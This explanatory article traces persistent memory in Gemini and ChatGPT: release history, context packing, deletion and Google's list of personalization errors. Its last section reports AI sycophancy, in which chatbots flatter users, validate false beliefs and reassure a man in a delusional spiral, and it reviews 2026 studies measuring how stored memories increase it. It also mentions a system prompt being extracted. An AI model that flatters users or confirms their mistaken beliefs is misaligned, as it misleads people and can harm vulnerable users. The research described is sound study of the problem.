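# Gemini's Saved Info and Personal Context: Persistent Memory in Chat Assistants

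## What Gemini remembers and how it uses it

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, available through a website, phone apps and a spoken mode called Gemini Live. At first it kept nothing between conversations, so users had to repeat what they had already explained. In November 2024 Google began to add persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. The first version stored short facts that users had chosen to save. Two years later, Gemini also uses earlier chats and, with permission, information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube, Search history and several other Google services.

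### Memory as stored text

The name Gemini covers both the app and the language models that run inside it, and memory belongs to the app. A language model is a huge collection of numbers, its weights, which Google sets in training. Saving a fact in Gemini does not alter those numbers. The app keeps a piece of text outside the model and later places it in the context window, the text that a model can read at once when it writes an answer. In the simplest form:

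prompt = stored memories + new question

Suppose a user writes "I am vegetarian" and asks Gemini to remember it. The app stores the sentence with the user's account. Three weeks later, in a new chat, the same user asks for recipes. The model receives more than the user has just typed: a line such as "The user is vegetarian", and then the request. It produces meatless recipes for the same reason it would have if the user had typed the restriction again. (A real prompt also holds Google's own instructions and the conversation so far, but the principle is the same.)

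Because the memory is only text, Google can remove it without retraining anything. A stored fact has no special authority over the other text in the context window, and the model can overuse, misread or overlook it. Google also trains later models on some chats, but that is a separate process that doesn't depend on the memory feature.

### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Google's first release was a settings page called Saved info, which opened on 19 November 2024 to subscribers to the paid tier then named Gemini Advanced. They could enter facts on the page or mention them in a chat. *Google gemini chatbot memory* (techyes, 2024) gives the examples of a job as an accountant and a wish to see only vegetarian recipes. OpenAI had given ChatGPT's paying users a memory feature seven months earlier. Free users of Gemini got Saved info in February 2025. According to *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page*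 (Free Press Journal, 2026), subscribers could bring earlier conversations into a new one from that same month, though at that stage they had to ask each time.

*Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) announced a March 2025 experiment that let Gemini consult a user's Search history as well as what the user had told it. Users selected "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu and gave permission. For each prompt, the model determined whether past searches would improve the answer. The app could show which data it had used in a reply.

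The August 2025 release mattered more because it changed a default. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) reported a new settings page, Personal context, with a switch that lets Gemini learn from past conversations without being asked. The switch was on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of someone who once discussed comic-book characters and later asks for a birthday party theme; Gemini might suggest one based on their favorite character. To keep a conversation separate, users could start a temporary chat, which neither uses nor adds to the assistant's memory.

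In its launch post, Google mentioned "select countries" but not subscriptions. Its later post for Canadian users, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, shows that paying subscribers had the setting first. Free users waited until February 2026, when *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (Li, 2026) reported a worldwide rollout that excluded Europe.

By then Google had launched Personal Intelligence, its name for Gemini's personalization, which includes optional access to other Google apps. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, described standing in line at a tire shop without knowing his minivan's tire size. Gemini suggested all-weather tires, citing family road trips it had found in Google Photos, and read the van's license plate from a picture.

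In March 2026 Google added a way to import memories from rival chatbots as text. Sanglaji (2026) explains in *Make the switch* that Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the other chatbot. That chatbot writes a summary of what it has stored about the user, and the user copies the summary into Gemini. Users can also upload a whole chat history as a ZIP file. Google renamed the "past chats" feature "memory" at the same time.

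By June, Gemini Live could use the same memories, according to a test in *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (Li, 2026), even though the Android settings page still listed the feature as "coming soon". Memory summary, a page where users can read and edit what the assistant remembers about them, followed in November.

| Release | Who could use it | Default | What the user could see and delete |
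|---|---|---|---|
| Saved info, November 2024 | Paying subscribers, in English; free users from February 2025 | Empty until the user added something | Every entry, with edit and delete |
| Recall of past chats, February 2025 | Paying subscribers | Only on request | The chats themselves |
| Search-history experiment, March 2025 | Free and paying adults in most countries, Europe largely excepted | Off | The data sources behind an answer; Search history |
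| Personal context, August 2025 | Subscribers in select countries; free users outside Europe from February 2026 | On | Saved entries and past chats, but no page of learned details |
| Temporary chats, August 2025 | All users, over several weeks | The user starts each one | Nothing in the chat history; Google keeps the text for up to 72 hours |
| Personal Intelligence, January 2026 | US subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans; all US users from March | Connected apps off | The list of connected apps; sources, when the answer names them |
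| Import from other chatbots, March 2026 | Personal accounts of adults outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | The user starts it | Imported chats, in the activity log |
| Memory in Gemini Live, by June 2026 | US users, in English | Follows the text-chat settings | As in text chat |
| Memory summary, November 2026 | US adults with a paid plan, in English | Requires Memory and saved activity | Learned details by category, with edit, delete and a history of changes |

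Europe has since partly caught up. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* both report that memory from past chats arrived with the import tools, again on by default. Yet Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on users' consent under EU and UK data protection law. It is not obvious how relying on consent fits with a setting that is on by default.

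In July 2026, the beta for connected apps was available to adults with personal accounts worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page. Until March, only paying subscribers in the US had it. That month it became free for all Gemini users in the country, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

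### Saved facts, learned details and app data

Gemini's memory now has three sources, and a user who wants to remove something needs to know which one it came from.

Saved facts are the simplest kind of memory. Google now calls them "Instructions for Gemini" in most places and keeps them until the user deletes them. When a saved fact has influenced an answer, the label "Your saved info" usually appears among the sources below the answer, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

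Gemini also learns details from chats without such an instruction. Google states that when Memory is on, Gemini refers to the chats in a user's activity log and uses them to generate "personalised insights". These may include sensitive information that the user mentioned in passing. A user can stop Gemini from personalizing answers with something from a past chat by deleting that chat.

Until November 2026, users had no single page for viewing these details. They could ask Gemini what it knew about them, but Ellis (2026) reports in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that the answers were inconsistent and often partial. Memory summary sorts the details under headings such as background, relationships, work and interests. Users can rewrite the text or type a correction in plain language. Officially, only paying adults in the US have it, but Keverenge (2026) reports opening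 it in a browser with a free account outside the US in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, and Ellis did the same.

Ellis also tried deleting a fact from her summary. She had told Gemini in an Afrikaans conversation that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. After she typed an instruction to remove it, Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it still had some record that she had changed something about cats in her summary. There is no single button for a complete wipe. Ellis says it requires switching Memory off, deleting the chats, and turning off Keep activity, the setting that saves chats to the account.

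Connected apps provide the widest range of data. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and related services), Photos, YouTube, Contacts, Wallet, and a group of Search services that includes Maps and Shopping. Wallet data can include payment methods and information about linked financial accounts. Data from connected apps is harder to delete because the original stays in the app it came from. A Google help page from March 2026 tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app, since Gemini may otherwise find the fact in an old chat or get it from the app again. Even deleting the original email or photo may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

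The same help page describes a switch that turns personalization off for one chat. This does less than a temporary chat. Gemini will not use the user's memories in that conversation, but it still saves the conversation to the activity log, where it can affect later chats. Personalization is on again in the next chat.

### How context packing works

A few saved facts fit easily into any prompt, but fifteen years of email is too much. Google's fullest account of how it handles this is *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a short paper from January 2026 by a member of its staff. Gemini 3, the model then in use, had a context window of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so software has to choose what the model will read. Google calls this "context packing", which means finding the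 relevant pieces of personal data, condensing them and placing them in what the paper calls the model's working memory.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a list of restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The system first decides whether a question is general or personal. It answers general questions quickly, without using personal data. This request is personal because it doesn't say which trip or hotel the user means, and the user may see the word "Personalizing" while the app works.

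The model then runs its own searches. It looks for the trip in recent emails, which can supply the hotel reservation and the flight's arrival time. It also looks for signs of the user's tastes, such as past restaurant bookings and saved places, and it can search photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. Part of this searching uses dense retrieval, which represents each item as a list of numbers so that a computer can match items by meaning. A search for restaurants can then find an email headed "Your table is confirmed", although the two share no words.

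The system selects from all this and puts the selection into the context window along with the question. The model then lists restaurants near that hotel that are similar to those where the user has eaten before. The simple formula still holds, except that "stored memories" now means a selection that the software assembles for each question.

In May 2026 Google also removed the need for the user to ask a question. Daily Brief, which Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describe as a personalized overview of the day, draws priorities from connected apps and Gemini chats and suggests next steps.

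Venkatachary's paper explains the idea of context packing but not the engineering, such as how the system ranks what it finds or how much it packs, and it reports no measurements of accuracy. Google has published even less about past chats. It has not explained whether Gemini condenses each chat as it ends or periodically reviews the whole log, whether the model receives one standing summary with every question or a new selection each time, or how the software decides that a remark is worth keeping. The privacy notice lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the material that Gemini generates, and Ellis's Afrikaans text about cats came back in English, so at least some of what users see is rewritten rather than quoted. Google has not said whether the Memory summary page displays the same text that the model reads.

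### The failures Google lists

Venkatachary is more open about errors and lists eight kinds, nearly all with a short example. The paper gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it how common these errors are.

The first on the list is over-personalization, Google's term for answers that rely too much on what the assistant believes about the user. The paper also calls it "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops asks for help planning a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and is told only about running socks. In both cases the stored fact is true but has little bearing on the question, so the error is hard to fix by improving the stored facts.

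In other cases the system draws a false conclusion from real data. Gemini may recommend heavy metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that the user bought as a present for a brother. A household's shared YouTube account mixes several people's tastes. Woodward also describes a parent who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because their son plays. The model also tends to treat transactions as final, so it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. These errors occur because account records seldom include the reason for an action.

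The model can also get timing wrong. It may treat an upcoming application deadline as past. It may miss a divorce or a death in the family, and suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. These errors follow fairly directly from retrieval, because old emails about a marriage stay in Gmail after the marriage ends, and nothing in them marks them as out of date. The paper also mentions confused family roles, such as a mother taken for a grandmother, and incomplete answers, such as a summary of last month that covers only a fraction of it.

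Google's standard remedy is for the user to correct Gemini in the chat, but the last item on the list is that corrections do not always hold. For example, a user may write "I don't usually eat steak" and still get a steakhouse suggestion a week later. Google says only that this happens more often with ambiguous prompts. Judging from the design, a likely reason is that a correction is just more text, which has an effect only if the software includes it in the later prompt and the model gives it more weight than several old steakhouse bookings. Ellis is therefore describing the intended behavior when she writes that a Gemini which remembers a vegetarian "will only suggest recipes without meat". Editing the Memory summary may be more reliable than correcting Gemini in a chat, but if the mistaken idea came from a connected app, Gemini can still retrieve the receipt or photo behind it.

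## ChatGPT's memory compared with Gemini's

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of free and paying users on 13 February 2024, nine months before Google released Saved info. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. The first version of Gemini's memory could have done this only if the parent had asked Gemini to save the fact.

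### The changes since 2024

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, got memory on 29 April 2024 outside Europe and Korea. Free users got it by 5 September, and ChatGPT began to show a notice whenever it updated its memories.

The most important change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations instead of only a list of saved memories. Six days later it could also use memories to word its web searches. OpenAI extended the chat history feature to European subscribers on 8 May but left it off by default. On 3 June free users received a lighter version that covers recent conversations. Those in Europe had to turn it on, while elsewhere it was turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled.

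Several later releases helped users manage a growing memory. On 22 August 2025 OpenAI added project-only memory. A project in ChatGPT is a group of related chats and files, and this setting stops ChatGPT from carrying information between the project and other conversations. Users originally had to choose it when they created the project, but since 14 August 2026 they can change it afterwards. On 15 October 2025 ChatGPT started ranking saved memories by recency and how often the user discussed the topic, to keep the list from filling up. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI improved the search for details in subscribers' past chats and added links to the chats used in an answer. On 5 May 2026 it gave all personal plans a fuller list of sources and let ChatGPT personalize subscribers' answers using their stored files and a connected Gmail account.

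OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026, starting with US subscribers, and added a page called the memory summary. Google gave its own page the same name five months later. On 12 June OpenAI added a command that deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off. On 27 August it added an option for temporary chats to use existing memories. Since 20 October users have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, and new messages in a locked chat don't affect answers elsewhere. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's notes that runs to 2 December, lists no further change to what ChatGPT remembers from chats, though it includes a November feature that saves a photo, such as one of the user's dog, for later image requests.

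### Saved memories and the profile

The list of saved memories is the older of two layers. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how saved memories reach the model, but the programmer Simon Willison found out by getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of the user's first message. He describes what he found in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement. The prompt included a tool called "bio". The model sent the tool whatever it should remember, and the text appeared in a section called "model set context" in later conversations. Saved memories therefore worked like Gemini's saved facts, as text in the prompt. Willison was describing the original feature, and OpenAI may have changed the details since.

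The newer layer is a memory profile, a short text about a user that software distills from past conversations and gives to the model with a new question. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that announced the June 2026 version, gives the fullest account of it. "Dreaming" is the company's name for a background process that reviews many conversations to update the profile. An early form supplemented the saved list from April 2025. The June 2026 version can work without the list, though users can switch back to the old system where OpenAI offers the choice.

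OpenAI made the change mainly because saved memories went out of date. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the note stayed the same after July. In the post's example, a user who has returned home asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT uses the stale memory to recommend all-night restaurants in Singapore. Dreaming updates the memory to say the trip took place in July 2026, so ChatGPT recommends places near the user's home in California instead.

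The profile's weakness is that, as a summary, it leaves things out. A passing remark about liking Thai food may or may not influence a later lunch suggestion. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind.

OpenAI tested three versions of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, on whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. It reports improvement on all three measures. As OpenAI describes them, none of these tests checks whether ChatGPT leaves out facts irrelevant to the question. Using such facts is over-personalization, the first error on Google's list, and OpenAI's results are little help in judging how often ChatGPT does it.

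When chat-history memory appeared, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* criticized the company for not clearly explaining how it differed from the original feature. The 2026 post explains much of the difference, but OpenAI's announcements and help pages still do not show the text that the model receives from the profile. The summary page is not a substitute for that text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the page as a quick overview under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says it may omit details. Google has not shown what text Gemini receives from its summary either.

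### The two products in late 2026

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes a memory | The user, by asking; ChatGPT, during chats and through a background process | The user, by asking or typing in settings; Gemini, from saved chats |
| What is on by default | Memory, in most countries; chat-history memory launched switched off in Europe. Apps need connecting first | Memory, including in Europe. Connected apps are off |
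| Whether an answer shows that memory was used | A Sources button can list chats, saved memories, instructions, files and emails, but may miss some | A label usually marks saved facts, sometimes wrongly; the answer may name the app data it used |
| How to inspect memories | Summary page or saved list, depending on the account; asking ChatGPT | Memory summary, officially for paying US adults; list of saved facts; asking Gemini |
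| How to delete memories | Edit or clear the summary; delete saved memories, source chats and files; disconnect apps | Edit the summary; delete saved facts and source chats; disconnect apps |
| Outside data | Gmail, Google Calendar, Contacts and Drive, Outlook, iCloud Mail, Dropbox and others; in the US, health records and bank accounts | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube, Contacts, Wallet, and Search services including Maps |
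| Where and for whom | Free and paid plans; the June 2026 version may not have reached every account | Chat memory for free and paying users, with Europe added in 2026; connected apps for adults outside the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria |

Deletion differs more between the two apps than the table suggests. Deleting a Gemini chat stops the app from using information from that chat to personalize answers. In ChatGPT, a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject.

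Starting over is quicker in ChatGPT. One command clears the summary and turns memory off, whereas Ellis needed several steps in Gemini. The old chats remain, however, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

Unlike Gemini's temporary chats, ChatGPT's can now use memory if the user chooses this at the start. They still add nothing to memory unless the user saves the conversation. Someone could therefore ask for gift ideas based on what ChatGPT knows about their family, without a record of the gift turning up later.

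### Planning a weekend trip with each

Suppose someone asks both assistants to plan a weekend away next month. She has told each of them in earlier chats that she photographs birds and dislikes noisy restaurants. Her Gmail holds a train ticket to York for the second Friday of that month and a hotel booking for the same night. She has connected Gmail and Google Photos to Gemini but nothing to ChatGPT.

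ChatGPT starts from what she has told it. It might propose two days near a wetland reserve with a quiet place for dinner, then ask which weekend she is free and how much she wants to spend. In a similar demonstration by OpenAI, a user who will have a few free days after a work trip asks for a plan for Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the usual sights and suggests cocktails. With memory, it picks a bird park and a night safari, and advises against crowded food halls on the first evening because the user dislikes cramped seating. It then asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is already fixed.

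Gemini could find those last two facts itself, so she would have less to explain. Using the process Venkatachary describes, it would search her mail, find the ticket and the booking, and plan the weekend around York. It might also look at photos from earlier trips to see what kind of place she chooses.

The same search could also mislead Gemini, because the record of a ticket doesn't show why she bought it. If the ticket was for her sister, Gemini might plan the wrong person's weekend, much as it recommended heavy metal concerts to someone who had bought a present. ChatGPT would probably rely too heavily on a familiar subject, because its profile contains too little about the occasion. It might send her to a bird reserve when she is traveling with a friend who hates birds.

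Much of the contrast depends on her settings. If she connected Gmail to ChatGPT, it could find the York booking too. If she left Gemini's connected apps off, as they are by default, Gemini would have little more to work with than ChatGPT. The remaining design difference is that ChatGPT prepares its profile before she asks, while Gemini gathers material from her apps for each question. This difference is one of degree, since ChatGPT also searches past chats when they seem likely to help.

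### Google's data and the cost of switching

Google may have an advantage from the first conversation. ChatGPT has little information about a new user who has connected nothing, while Google may already hold fifteen years of that person's mail, photos and searches. Woodward says that connecting them takes a single tap. Some of this data is hard for a rival to get. OpenAI's release notes mention connections to several Google services, but none to Google Photos, YouTube or Search history. Woodward's tire-shop story depended on photos of road trips and of a license plate, which a ChatGPT user would have had to find and upload.

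Gemini's advantage is much smaller for mail and calendars. ChatGPT subscribers have been able to connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts since August 2025, and several accounts at once since August 2026. OpenAI also connects ChatGPT to Google's competitors, including Outlook, Dropbox and, since October 2026, Apple's iCloud Mail. The services Google lists for Personal Intelligence are all its own, so Gemini can find little about a person who uses Outlook for mail and keeps their photos on an iPhone. OpenAI describes its Gmail connection as available worldwide on the main paid plans, while Google's own connected apps were still unavailable in Europe in July 2026.

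Google's data also helps only if users agree to share it. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of people who use its health feature let ChatGPT consult their connected health data without asking each time. These people had already chosen to connect their data, so the figure is weak evidence about everyone else. But it suggests that after the first permission, many prefer not to be asked again.

Neither Venkatachary's paper nor OpenAI's post compares the two products, so they don't show whether having more data gives Gemini better answers. Google's own list of failures gives some reason to doubt that it does, because several of them come from the mail and photos that are supposed to give Gemini its advantage.

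A counterargument is that none of this locks users into a product, because memories are text they can take with them. Google's import tool lets people who leave ChatGPT bring that text to Gemini. Pasting in a summary transfers less than uploading the whole chat history, since the summary contains only what ChatGPT outputs at that moment. Neither method recreates the separation between projects or app permissions. Still, someone who mainly wants an assistant to know their job, diet and writing style can switch in a few minutes.

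Moving from Gemini to ChatGPT takes more manual work. OpenAI's release notes list no comparable import tool. A Gemini user can paste a summary into ChatGPT and ask it to remember the contents, or put the summary in custom instructions, the standing directions that users write for ChatGPT. Since July 2026, subscribers have been able to write 5,000 characters of custom instructions, up from 1,500, which is enough for a fairly detailed self-description.

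Import therefore does more to help users leave ChatGPT than to help them leave Gemini. Most of the information ChatGPT has about a person came from conversations, and Google now has a tool for copying those conversations. Much of the information Gemini can use comes from services such as Gmail and Google Photos, which people keep for other reasons and will probably go on using if they switch to ChatGPT. If they return to Gemini a year later, it can search that year's mail and pictures as well.

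## Whether memory makes assistants more sycophantic

Assistants with memory can store a user's opinions as well as travel plans and dietary needs. A model that has read those opinions may agree with, flatter or mirror the user when the question calls for correction or a neutral answer. Researchers call this sycophancy. Models do it even without memory, so this section considers how much memory adds to it.

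### How the worry arose

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model handled memory.

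OpenAI wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. By its own account, its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it was unlikely to find such evidence. ChatGPT had also gained its memory of past chats only two weeks before the update, so users who noticed a change that spring couldn't easily tell which release had caused it.

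Press reports that summer drew the connection more firmly. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, an August 2025 New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. He talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. The reporters noted that a rise in delusional chats seemed to coincide with the arrival of memory across chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told them that a new chat was no longer really fresh, because it pulled in earlier context.

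Brooks's case is weaker evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic than it looks. Within eight hours of his first question, ChatGPT had told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He started on the free version, which according to OpenAI's release notes could not yet draw on past chats, and upgraded sometime in the first week. The flattery therefore probably began without that feature. The reporters gave short excerpts of the conversation to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both models continued it much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini from scratch, Gemini estimated the chance that it was true at near 0%. The accumulated text of the conversation seems to have mattered most. Memory is a concern because it can carry some of that text into the next conversation.

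In response to such reports, a Google spokesperson referred the reporters to a company page which warns that chatbots may favor plausible text over accurate text. The same month, Google switched on Gemini's memory of past chats. ChannelNews' *Google’s Gemini Gingerly Rolls Out Better Memory* mentioned the delusional chats in its coverage of the launch and quoted a spokesperson who stressed that users could turn the feature off at any time. That option reasonably addresses concerns about control, but it helps less for someone like Brooks, who had no reason to turn anything off while he believed what he was reading.

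Families have since sued OpenAI. Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, counts more than 20 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, physical harm or death, and writes that many mention the memory upgrade. One concerns Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide at 40. His relatives allege that GPT-4o "stored and referenced user information across conversations in order to create deeper intimacy". They also blame its sycophancy and humanlike manner, so even a verdict in their favor might not show what memory contributed. OpenAI has defended its safety work and retired GPT-4o, and it maintains that its newer models are less sycophantic. Harrison Dupré also mentions mental health crises linked to Gemini, but the lawsuits she describes concern ChatGPT.

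Her article also includes a milder complaint from Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who told ChatGPT about his divorce while planning summer travel. He says it then kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage. This is cross-domain leakage, the use of a remembered fact in an answer where it is irrelevant. Researchers have tested for it alongside sycophancy.

### Experiments with and without memory

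Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by putting the same question to the same model with and without stored text about the user. Anecdotes and lawsuits can't separate that effect from everything else that changed in ChatGPT. Four teams published such experiments in 2026. All of them supplied the memory text themselves, and none tested the Gemini or ChatGPT apps.

Only Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026) used real people's chats. They had 38 US college students use a research chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only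 if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

With no context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were sycophantic by this definition. Memory profiles were associated with a rise of 45 percentage points for that model, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The 45 is a coefficient from a regression that also lets the effect of memory vary with a participant's gender and politics, so it applies to a reference group (people who are neither men nor liberals). Adding it to the 30% therefore doesn't give Gemini's rate for the average participant.

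The profiles had a much larger effect than the conversations they came from. When Jain and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a student's full chat history instead of a profile, the rate rose by 12 points. The profiles contained less information but came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If they are right, part of the problem comes from wording that companies could change. Another part doesn't depend on knowing the user, since unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised Gemini's rate by 9 points.

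The results for politics were different. The students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Including their chat history in the prompt did not significantly change the ratings by itself. The ratings rose only when the model could infer a student's politics from the chats, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Advice about a quarrel can't be marked right or wrong, so Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*. In their example, the question is whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model has a stored remark that the user was taught at school that it is. In a preliminary test, they asked three models factual questions with and without a familiar but false memory, and all three were less accurate with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest drop, from 56.1% to 40.2%. Its sycophancy rate, which measures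 how often its answers follow the false belief, rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Although the user in these tests doesn't ask the model to agree with anything, the model treats the belief in its context window as evidence.

### The highest and lowest figures

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, reports the most alarming numbers. Each test case pairs a question with 4 to 16 stored statements about the user. In one sycophancy case, an interior designer asks about a junior colleague's plan to put stain-resistant fabric on a sofa in a busy family room. The memories include the designer's view that looks should never give way to practicality. A sycophantic answer adopts that view, though the client's family would probably be glad of the fabric. In a leakage case, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries and gets a warning about deep water because the memories mention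 a near-drowning. This kind of leakage closely resembles what Google calls "tunnel vision".

The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97% of the sycophancy cases. Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 cases in which the model should use a memory. The table shows failure rates for some of the best-known models. For leakage and sycophancy, a model failed a case if at least one of its three answers was bad. The third column is based on one answer per case.

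| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Sycophancy, single answer | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 96.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 69.5% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 76% | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 99% | 5% |

Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories very well but was very bad at ignoring irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did better at both, missing even fewer helpful memories and leaking far less irrelevant memory into its answers. Both models failed most of the sycophancy cases.

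Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) got a much smaller number in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim or self-assessment that a model might wrongly endorse, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 24.3% to 33.6%. The rate rose for all 14 models, but the size of the increase varied widely, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

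The profile had to fit the user whose message followed, since a profile of a very different person made almost no difference on average. The effect also shrank to about 4 points when the researchers put a long stretch of unrelated math, science and coding between the profile and the message. That text alone slightly lowered the rate. Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable, so the effect of extra text probably depends on the model and the kind of text.

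Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers in the Meta study, including its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether it graded its own answers too leniently and found no clear sign that it did. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the figures may not hold for users who leave those modes on.

### Why the figures differ so much

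The 97% and 7-point figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 97% is the share of cases that models failed with memory present, while the 7 points are an increase over the same models without memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran their sycophancy cases on five models with the memories removed, about 30% still counted as failures, so memory accounts for much of their result but not all of it.

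The researchers also searched for failures deliberately. Their software generated combinations of memories and questions, tested them on three models, and kept refining those that produced the worst answers. The most effective combinations also had to produce bad answers on three other models before people checked them for realism. Cases chosen this way can show that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

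The rule that one bad answer in three counts as a failure explains little of Gemini's score, because Gemini 3 Pro failed 95.5% of the sycophancy cases with only one answer per case. The rule matters more for GPT-5.2, whose failure rate rises from 36% to 59%, and for leakage, where Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rises from 33.5% to 59.5%.

The studies also differ in where the user's opinion appears. The questions in PersistBench are neutral and the user's opinion appears only in the stored memories, so without them the model has no opinion to agree with. In the Meta study, the user's message already contains the claim, so a model that tends to agree can do so without a profile, which leaves less sycophancy for memory to add.

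The studies also use different standards for what counts as a failure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled every claim for validity so that warranted agreement would not count as one. Some PersistBench cases are more debatable. In one, the user is writing a book on astrology and compatibility and asks which signs of conflict a chapter about two partners should explain. The benchmark counts an answer based on the planets as sycophantic, though many writers would consider it help with their book.

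For these reasons, the 7-point figure is the better guide to how much a profile changes a model's behavior across a broad set of questions, while the 97% figure is a warning about questions where the user already holds a strong and mistaken view. Neither figure measures the Gemini app, where Google's software selects what the model reads and adds its own instructions, which could make sycophancy better or worse. All 14 models in one test became more agreeable after reading a profile. This is evidence of a broad increase, so OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had no such evidence now looks outdated.

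### Results for newer models

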